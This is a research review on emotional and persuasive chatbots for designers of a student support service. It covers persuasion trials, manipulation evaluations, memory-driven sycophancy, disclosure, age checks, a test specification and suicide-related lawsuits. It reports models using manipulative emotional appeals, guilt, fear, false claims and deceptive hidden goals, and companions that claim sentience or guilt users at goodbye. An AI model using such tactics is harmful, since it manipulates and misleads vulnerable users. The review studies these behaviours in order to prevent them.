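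Real wellbeing scores will rarely give such a clear answer. The British trial had about 800 people on each side of the comparison, enough to estimate the effect on emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations. With 200 students per version, the margin would be about twice as wide, and the versions would probably look the same. The team should therefore decide in advance how to break a tie. A sensible rule is to choose the version that produces less attachment and takes less of the time students spend with other people, because students may come to like a chatbot that is a little too plain but may find it hard to give up one they have grown attached to.

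The rule has an exception. If students abandon the plain version before the exercises can help them, some warmth is worth its cost.

A level of warmth that suits students would need a new trial before being used with isolated adults. Before that trial begins, the team should agree how much lost contact with other people would end it. They should start with a small group and track the individuals whose attachment to the model rises fastest, as well as the average.

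## Measuring how far emotional output persuades

A support chatbot may need to persuade as well as comfort, for instance when a student keeps putting off an appointment with a counsellor. Testing whether an emotional appeal would work best requires measuring how often a model uses such appeals, how much its text changes readers' feelings, and how much it changes what they believe or do. Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots measure the first or the third, but not the change in feelings.

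### How often models appeal to emotion

In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) collected persuasive arguments from twelve models on topics such as abortion and climate change. In some prompts they asked for emotional arguments, in some they asked for rational ones, and in some they left the style open. A program then counted the words in each answer that belonged to categories such as anxiety or certainty.

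When the prompt left the style open, the models used the fewest emotional words, although most models used more anger words than in the other two conditions. Prompts for emotional arguments produced more emotional words, as expected, but also more words associated with reasoning. Those words don't necessarily mean the arguments contained more reasoning. For example, "You know you will always regret it" contains words of insight and certainty but gives no reason. The study measured vocabulary and did not test the arguments on readers.

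Models can also choose emotional tactics without being asked to. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, including financial scams and misinformation, with GPT-4o playing the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, while Mistral-7B accepted most. The researchers looked for fifteen tactics. When models accepted a task, most relied chiefly on false information and manipulative emotional appeals.

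Claude 3.5 Sonnet used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it did accept. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals don't predict how it behaves once it has agreed. That is plausible, but each model's score covers only the tasks that model accepted, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

In another 100 tasks, all with harmless goals, the researchers either told the persuading model the target's weaknesses or withheld them, and scored each tactic from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Telling Claude the weaknesses raised its score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. A team that gives its chatbot notes on a student's fears and tells it to promote counselling should therefore check whether the chatbot exploits those fears.

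These models date from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded how persuasive the conversations were, and gave its own the highest average score. No person took part as a target, so the study is evidence about what models write but doesn't test whether people would give in.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and maligning other people. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

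In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained at least one manipulative tactic, and 8.8% did in the second. The most common tactics were fear, guilt and maligning others. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulative replies. This should concern any company that plans to give a support chatbot a sales target.

### Facts against stories in political conversations

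Researchers have studied chatbot persuasion mostly through politics. At the end of 2024, Jones and Bergen's review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* concluded that text written by models was about as persuasive as text written by people and that the effects were small. Much larger experiments have since found bigger effects.

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts. These included instructions to use facts and evidence, to tell stories and share personal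 experiences, and, in the most basic prompt, simply to be as persuasive as it could.

Compared with a control group, the basic prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points and the factual prompt by 10.60. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, so storytelling can't have beaten it by more than that. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

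Prompts that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But the claims became less reliable, probably because a model asked for a great many facts runs short of true ones. With the factual prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% for other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make up information became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

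At the same time, *Nature* published a second study, by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters' opinions moved by up to 10 points (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

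Lin's team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while the models used emotional appeals less often and with less effect. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a think-tank commentary, also lists storytelling, testimonials and stirring up anger among the less effective strategies. However, Lin's team had instructed the models to stay respectful and factual, so the study is a poor test of how persuasive a frightening or tearful chatbot would be. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims.

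A third set of experiments tested the role of facts more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then limited a model to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then.

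Shorter messages leave less room for both facts and sympathy. Participants rated the limited model about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and 7 points lower for making them feel understood, so the loss of facts is the likelier explanation for the drop in persuasion. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

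People were also bad at noticing false claims. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Changing what people do

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the best way to change people's opinions is also the best way to get them to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

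In the second of two experiments, conversations with a persuasive model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points relative to a neutral chat. The researchers compared eight prompts, including one that told the model to arouse emotion.

| Prompt | Increase in petition signing (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All techniques combined | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Starting with small commitments | 20.6 |
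| Emotion, anticipated regret, identity, or the impact of signing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Appealing to emotion got more signatures than giving facts, but by 4.4 points at most, and at least two other techniques got even more. Across the eight prompts, the effect on support for a petition did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing it. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

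This is the best evidence for the team with the hesitant student, who may already agree that counselling would help. Working out a day and time with the student looks more promising than listing facts about counselling or making an emotional plea. The evidence is indirect, though, because signing a petition is far easier than telling a stranger about one's problems.

A factual approach did very well when a model competed with professionals for real donations, although charity fundraisers often use emotional appeals. In one part of their comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. After a text conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice. Compared with a neutral chat,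 Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since participants couldn't hear or see them. The researchers also didn't test an emotional version of Claude, which might have raised more money or less. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers for arousing emotion, but they also rated it higher on all the other techniques, so they may just have been reporting that it had convinced them. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

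### Separating emotion from the rest of the message

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of emotion, because a reply that tells a moving story has less room for facts. If the story persuades less, the reason may be the missing facts rather than the emotion. To measure the effect of emotion alone, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change only the emotional wording.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) varied the emotional impact of English and German arguments while preserving their meaning, then asked people how convincing each version was. In more than half of cases, the change made no difference to people's judgements. Where it did, more emotion made an argument more convincing more often than less convincing. This suggests that emotion modestly helps an argument when the facts are equal, although a person can call an argument convincing without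 changing their mind.

Emotional wording doesn't always change what readers feel. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models added emotional framing to arguments, and people rated the emotional appeal of the originals and the rewrites. For 30 of the 32 combinations of model and technique, the rewrites scored higher on average than the originals. But the correlation between raters was only 0.20, so a passage that moved one person often didn't move another. The study also found that emotional framing made people worse at detecting fallacies. Emotion might therefore do harm by making bad arguments harder to recognise, even if it adds little to good ones.

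Asking people what persuaded them can also be misleading. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants who debated with a model rated personal stories as its most persuasive strategy and called half of the messages that used them persuasive. This appears to contradict the political experiments, but those measured opinions before and after the conversation. People may remember a story better than a list of statistics without being more influenced by it.

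DeepMind's results give reason to doubt that appeals to fear and guilt persuade people. In the policy conversations, a model told to manipulate people did so over three times as often as one that was not, but the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Maligning others and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more belief change.

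Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual tactics, so the model may have used fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting. They also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. The result doesn't prove that guilt backfires, but it gives developers no reason to expect guilt to work.

Manipulation had more effect in two other areas. In a financial exercise, more people strengthened their existing preference for an investment when the researchers told the model to manipulate them than when the model had only the hidden goal. In a health exercise about fictional food supplements, the instruction to manipulate also made people more likely to switch their preference. Without it, the model was less effective than a set of cards at strengthening preferences. The instruction covered several tactics, so these results can't be attributed to emotion alone,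 but they show that a null result in politics may not hold for health or money.

All these experiments used text, so they did not test the effect of voice. A trembling or affectionate voice might have a much stronger effect than the same words on a screen.

### Fraud and disinformation

Average effects on opinion are a poor guide to the danger of fraud, because fraud can be profitable even when nearly everyone ignores it. If a criminal contacts a million people and cheats 100 of them, the success rate is 0.01%. Even the largest of these experiments could not reliably detect an effect that small, but each victim might lose their savings.

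Romance scams differ from the experiments in other ways too. The fraudster may build a relationship over weeks, and the people who keep replying are likely to be more trusting or lonelier than average. A ten-minute conversation about tax policy is weak evidence of how they would respond. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. In the study of 472 unethical tasks, GPT-4o used manipulative emotional appeals more on a simulated "emotionally sensitive" target than on a resilient one (1.80 versus 1.12 out of 2). This shows that a model can adapt its tactics to a vulnerable target, but it doesn't show how many real people would lose money.

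The strongest reason for concern is that models can lower the cost of fraud and propaganda that depend on conversation. These have needed people to do the talking, and a model can hold many conversations at once. Refusals by the leading companies' models offer only partial protection, because anyone can download a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B and run it without a company's supervision. In the *Science* experiments, extra training for persuasion raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

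For disinformation, the finding that people don't notice false claims is more worrying than anything these studies found about emotion. A propagandist could confidently make many false claims in a calm, friendly tone. Filters for angry or frightening language would miss them, so a provider also needs to check whether the claims are true.

Hackenburg and colleagues think exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for influence on a mass scale. They note that covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations, but that platforms restrict who can contact whom. Their own participants were paid, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, but few people would give a stranger's political message that much attention.

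### A 3-point effect and a million messages

Suppose a health service writes an emotional message about flu vaccination. In an experiment with paid participants, the message raises their belief that vaccination is worthwhile by an average of 3 points out of 100. The service then sends it to a million people.

An average change of 3 points could come from everyone moving by 3, or from one person in ten moving by 30 while the rest do not move, so it does not mean that 30,000 people in a million will change their minds. The average also applies only to people who read the message. If 50,000 of the million (5%) read it, the average change across the whole million is 0.15 points.

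Suppose every reader moves up by exactly 3 points, and this takes 2% of them past the midpoint of the scale. Then 1,000 people go from doubting that vaccination is worthwhile to believing it. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average reader is 1.2 points above where they started, and some of the 1,000 will have gone back to doubting. These figures measure belief, so the service would have to count vaccinations separately. Changing 1,000 minds could still be worth the price of one message, but the same arithmetic would apply to a false message about vaccines.

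The 3 points also don't show that the emotion had an effect. To test that, the experiment needs a control message that states the same facts in plain wording at the same length. It also needs an unrelated message, to show how people would have answered anyway. The results below are invented.

| Message | Worry about flu after reading (0–100) | Belief that vaccination is worthwhile (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
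| Unrelated | 20 | 50.0 |
| Facts in plain wording | 24 | 52.4 |
| Same facts in frightening wording | 38 | 53.0 |

Compared with the unrelated message, the frightening message raises belief by 3 points and the plain one raises it by 2.4. The emotional wording therefore adds only 0.6 points of belief, although it adds 14 points of worry. A team that measured only worry would conclude that the wording was very effective, and a team that didn't test the plain message would attribute all 3 points to fear. A fourth message, with the frightening wording but no facts, would show whether fear can change the belief by itself.

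Detecting an effect as small as 0.6 points takes a very large sample. If belief scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect size is 0.024, and the formula used earlier for chatbot trials gives about 27,000 people per group. Measuring people's beliefs beforehand and adjusting for them would cut that to about 10,000 if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8. A study with a few hundred readers would probably miss the effect.

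The health service can act before it settles the question. It should send the plain version unless the frightening one clearly leads more people to get vaccinated, because the plain version provides most of the benefit without making thousands of readers more anxious.

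## Setting limits: disclosure, consent, memory and age

A support chatbot writes far more replies than any team can read, so the team must set limits in advance. These cover what the chatbot tells students about itself, how emotional its replies may become, what it remembers, how long a session lasts and who may use it. Researchers have tested AI labels and memory in experiments with hundreds or thousands of people, but most of the other limits are based on recommendations.

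### What an AI label does to a comforting reply

Yin and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of its label. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, which was sometimes mislabeled. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than replies from untrained people did, but labeling a reply as AI lowered the ratings. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out and participants felt equally heard by people and AI, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out.

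Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had an AI write every reply and varied only whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a person had written them. In one study, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Those who believed another participant was writing to them rated the reply's empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who believed an AI was. This means a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

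Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people and found a gap of 0.47. Zhao reports two different sets of averages, but in both the human label added less than one point out of ten.

An AI label hurts a reply's reception most when the reply claims to share a feeling or to care. Rubin and colleagues found that such replies accounted for most of the effect, and in Zhao's data the penalty for expressions of understanding was not statistically significant. The label should therefore hurt a reply like "You prepared for weeks and it went wrong in ten minutes" less than one like "My heart aches for you."

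Telling readers that a person worked with an AI doesn't seem to make the advice come across as more empathetic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, and 0.26 less when it was labelled as coming from a person and an AI together. If a clinic tells patients that a doctor checked the AI's draft, they may therefore find the advice no more empathetic than if the AI had worked alone.

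A provider could make its chatbot more comforting by letting users think a person was writing, but this would deceive them, and the comfort would depend on their never finding out. Disclosure also reduces comfort less than these experiments suggest, because they compare an AI label with a false human label, while someone who has just opened a chatbot app already knows roughly what it is.

Disclosure also lets people choose between human and AI empathy. In the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants repeatedly chose between two decks of replies, truthfully labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, so they knowingly picked the AI deck about 40% of the time.

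Labelling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive, however. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Policy messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants had noticed the labels and believed them.

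### Repeated reminders

Some laws, including ones in New York and California, require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that these reminders may do little for users who are attached to a chatbot and could hurt isolated users.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives two researchers' reasons for doubting such reminders. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to software. Many confide in it for that very reason, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. It could also make a person with no other support feel more alone, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

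This was an opinion paper, not a trial, but users' accounts support part of its argument. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour and Chang, 2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who found that knowledge painful because the chatbot kept claiming to be "real". If a chatbot never makes such claims, a reminder that it is artificial conflicts less with what it has said.

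Other researchers favour reminders. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen says chatbots are so convincing that some users don't realise they aren't real. Both sides could be right about different users. No published trial seems to compare people who get repeated reminders with people who don't, and Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority".

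Until somebody runs that trial, a team should disclose once at the start and again whenever a user asks or seems confused. If the law requires a timed notice, the team can at least avoid placing it directly under a message about having nobody to talk to.

### Consent and a cap on strength

Researchers who build steering methods have proposed limits on their use. Banayeeanzade and colleagues want developers to tell users when steering is active, obtain consent for persuasive uses, cap its strength, log its settings and restrict it for vulnerable groups. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, recommend steering only for transparent uses that the user directs, such as adjusting the tone of a piece of writing. These proposals come from the ethics sections of technical papers, and neither team tested whether they protect anyone.

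Consent to emotional persuasion means most when a student agrees to a specific purpose, for example by tapping "Yes, encourage me to go to my counselling appointment". Accepting ten pages of terms at sign-up conveys very little consent, and the student may be in a much worse state by the time the persuasion starts.

A settings log records which prompt, vector and strength produced each reply, so a team can trace a batch of bad replies to its cause. The log doesn't need the text of the conversation, but it can still reveal private information if the software picks the tone from the user's detected mood, because an entry such as "comfort, high" then shows that the user was upset.

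Restrictions for vulnerable people are harder to apply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that people may be more susceptible if they are stressed or lonely, trust AI highly or have little experience with digital technology. Many of a support chatbot's users fit this description. The team would do better to choose a limit that is safe for a lonely user and apply it to everybody. It would also not have to work out who is lonely.

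A cap on steering strength that keeps the text readable is not necessarily safe. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a few layers worked at strengths of roughly 1 to 8, but steering toward joy at a readable strength still weakened the model's refusals. In the British dose-response trial, attachment peaked at a strength where the text was fully coherent. Developers also shouldn't rely on steering working less well in some languages. Reichman and colleagues call this unevenness "an inherent boundary", but even in Hindi, where steering worked worst, it raised the rate at which their models identified the target emotion by about 50 percentage points.

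A cap on the multiplier also does not limit warmth from other sources, such as the prompt or the model's original training. A better limit caps the warmth raters see in the finished replies, and is checked late in a conversation as well as early. In a two-day pilot with 119 people for *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) noticed their model escalating the emotional content of conversations about relationships, and they rewrote its instructions before the main trial.

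### Claims of feeling

Suppose a student asks the chatbot, "Do you care about me?" A developer who forbids all claims of emotion might have it answer, "I'm a program and I have no feelings." A developer who allows qualified claims might let it say, "I can't be sure what I feel, but I notice something like concern when you tell me this."

The flat denial is easy to test for and gives the student no reason to feel responsible for the chatbot. But nobody knows for certain that it is true. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, but this does not prove that none is.

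The qualified answer, "I notice something like concern", is more modest, but readers may still take it as a sign of consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people judged from a sample conversation how likely a chatbot was to be conscious. Emotional language and the chatbot's reflection on its own thinking were both strongly associated with higher ratings, while displays of knowledge were associated with lower ones. The qualified answer has both of the features associated with higher ratings, and its opening hedge may add to the effect because it sounds like introspection.

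Either rule can fail in long, intimate conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of users who all came to treat a chatbot as sentient. In all but one log, the chatbot had claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These were extreme cases, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but they do show which kinds of conversation to test.

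A short factual answer avoids most of these problems: "I'm an AI. There's no good evidence that programs like me have feelings, so I won't say that I do." The chatbot can then return to the student's question, which may be about whether anybody cares. It loses little by not talking about feelings of its own, since the program Picard tested in the 1990s eased users' frustration without using the word "I".

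Any rules for AI companions should prohibit some statements outright. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user, asked for reassurance that the user loved them, or claimed that family and friends wouldn't understand. Each of these makes it harder for the user to leave or to confide in someone else.

### What the chatbot remembers

A chatbot usually remembers a user through a summary that software writes after each conversation and adds to the model's input in the next one. A student, for example, doesn't have to explain the same bereavement every week. The two largest experiments give little support to the common assumption that this memory also creates attachment.

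In the main trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had notes on the earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a questionnaire for another, and neither for the third. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed, by about the same amount.

In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose model had notes saw it as slightly more of a friend (by 3.0 points out of 100) and thought AI seemed slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

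Memory may also lead people to share more personal information. A computer count found that participants in the five-day trial disclosed an average of 3.34 personal details per conversation with the model that had memory notes and 3.04 with the one that didn't. The difference just missed statistical significance, though disclosures also rose faster from day to day with memory. Participants' own reports showed no difference, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) found that people who felt that an AI remembered them disclosed more deeply in the next session, and that deeper disclosure in turn predicted a stronger sense of being remembered.

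The better-supported objection to memory is that it encourages sycophancy. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user increased its tendency to agree too readily by 45%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found that they produced more sycophancy than showing the model the old conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from those conversations, possibly because a note such as "believes her tutor hates her" records the belief without the doubts she expressed around it.

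These results favour a short memory over none. The chatbot can store a student's goals and appointments, which it needs, and leave out fears and opinions, which a model can echo or exploit. Namvarpour and Chang recommend giving users control of the memory. That helps people who check the notes, but many won't, so old notes should also expire automatically. As a result, the chatbot will sometimes lose information the student wanted it to keep.

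### Breaks and session limits

The evidence for breaks comes from research on phone use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week field experiment with 280 people in which an app made them wait briefly before opening certain other apps and gave them the option to cancel. They opened those apps 57% less. The effect of reminders may fade, though. The paper also cites smartwatch prompts whose effect on screen time diminished over two weeks.

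Nobody seems to have published a comparable test in chatbots, and the phone result may not apply to them. A wait interrupts a habit, such as opening a video app without thinking, but a student who opens a support chatbot at two in the morning may have a reason, and a delay could feel like rejection. In an American trial, a two-week break from AI slightly reduced loneliness, but this is also weak evidence for session limits because participants gave up AI assistants altogether.

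A hard limit may also end a conversation just as someone has started to explain what is wrong. A suggestion to pause that the student can dismiss is safer. It should come at the end of an exercise, and the chatbot shouldn't follow it with a line that makes leaving feel unkind.

### Checking age

Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. Namvarpour and Chang found that teenagers used them to explore their identity and rehearse relationships, but that some encountered unwanted romantic or sexual role-play. A provider that wants to keep minors out, or give them a stricter version, can check users' ages in several ways.

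| Method | How it works | How it fails | Cost to privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | The user enters a date of birth | A child enters a false one | Very low |
| Identity document | A service checks a passport or licence | Some adults have none, and children borrow them | High, especially if the service keeps a copy |
| Face estimation | Software guesses age from a photo | Errors are common near the age limit | Moderate to high |
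| Inference from use | Software guesses age from messages and habits | Adults can write like teenagers, and the reverse | High, because it analyses private conversations |
| Confirmation by a third party | A school, parent or phone company vouches for the user | It depends on the third party's records | Low, if the provider receives only a yes or no |

Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people try to use a chatbot for adults and 1,000 of them are under 18. A check that stops 90% of the minors and wrongly stops 5% of the adults will turn away 900 minors and 450 adults, and let in 100 minors. A third of the people it stops are adults, who must hand over a document or go without the chatbot. These errors matter more for a support service than for a game, because embarrassed people may not try again.

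### A specification for a student chatbot

Suppose a university offers a support chatbot to students aged 18 and over and uses a prompt to control its tone. The chatbot's opening message is: "This is an AI program set to write in a warm tone. It isn't a person or a therapist. It saves your goals and appointments, and you can view or delete them at any time."

The numerical limits below are judgements that another team might reasonably change.

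| Rule | Test before release | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted emotions: concern, encouragement, calm, and pleasure at good news. No anger, fear or romantic affection. | Ten raters name the emotion in 200 replies. At least 95% of replies must fit the list. | Partly tested: joy and anger both had side effects |
| Strength cap: an average relationship-seeking score of 3 out of 10, with no rise during a conversation | Raters score the 1st, 10th and 20th replies without knowing their order | The dose effect is tested, but the figure of 3 is not |
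| Forbidden appeals: needing or missing the user, being the only one who understands, guilt at goodbye | 300 conversations that include goodbyes, refusals and declarations of love, with no failures | Users' reports |
| Disclosure: the opening message, repeated on request | After a first session, at least 95 of 100 students can say what the chatbot is and what it saves | Label effects are tested, but this wording is not |
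| Claims of feeling: the short factual answer only | Testers ask directly, then again after 30 affectionate messages | Correlational studies |
| Persuasion: only towards a goal the student has agreed to | Testers withdraw consent halfway through, and the encouragement must stop | Recommendation |
| Memory: goals and appointments only, deleted after 90 days | 500 factual questions with and without notes, and at most 1 percentage point more errors with them | Sycophancy from memory is tested |
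| Breaks: one suggestion after 45 minutes, with no cut-off | Random assignment to the suggestion or none, comparing distress and time with other people | Tested only on phones |
| Age: the university login confirms "18 or over" and nothing else | Testers try to enter with accounts belonging to younger students | Recommendation |

Published benchmarks can supply some of the test material. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with stored notes full of strong opinions, to test whether a model repeats the opinions. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far models reinforce one-sided attachments over several turns of conversation.

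A chatbot that passes n test conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 300 conversations, that limit is 1%. If students say goodbye to the chatbot 50,000 times a year, it could still respond with a guilt trip as many as 500 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a failure. Another model can generate these by playing the student, and people can check a sample of the pass-or-fail verdicts.

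## Preparing for users in crisis

A support chatbot usually answers distress by acknowledging it, but in a crisis this can do harm. Suppose a student writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." The reply "I can see why you'd think that" sounds kind, but the student may take it as agreement that others would be better off. "That sounds unbearably painful" accepts the feeling without endorsing the belief. Similarly, a user who believes the neighbours are spying on them needs someone to take the fear seriously without confirming the spying. Someone who has settled on a plan to die may sound calm or even cheerful, and a chatbot that matches this mood will miss the danger.

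Therapists sometimes decline to mirror a client and offer a different interpretation, so that the client can see their own as one of several. Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) call these moments "calibrated mismatches" in their clinical review, *The Digital Mirror*. They argue that chatbots tend to comply instead, unless developers train them with enough clinical sensitivity. Their argument is clinical rather than experimental, but it fits the experiment in which steering Claude towards "loving" made it praise a frightened user's prophetic paintings.

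*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long chatbot conversations can make people confident in outlandish beliefs. In the model, restricting a sycophantic chatbot to facts made this less likely but did not prevent it.

True statements can mislead when they are chosen selectively. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague is spying on them. The chatbot mentions ten true facts, independent of one another and each twice as likely if the colleague is a spy, and leaves out all the evidence against it. A user who takes these facts for a fair sample should double the odds ten times, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which is a probability of about 91%.

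### Deaths and lawsuits

Most of the public information about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits, in which each side selects the evidence that helps it.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that a chatbot had pushed him to it. In January 2026, the two sides agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

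Google and the app's two founders were also part of the settlement, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas agreed to settle similar cases. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

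Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their seven claims, listed in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

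OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, quoted by Metz, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had violated its terms of use.

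Both sides could be describing the same transcript accurately, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give harmful replies in between. If OpenAI's count is right, the case also shows that referrals alone aren't always enough. When someone still isn't getting help after 20 recommendations, the chatbot needs to try something else.

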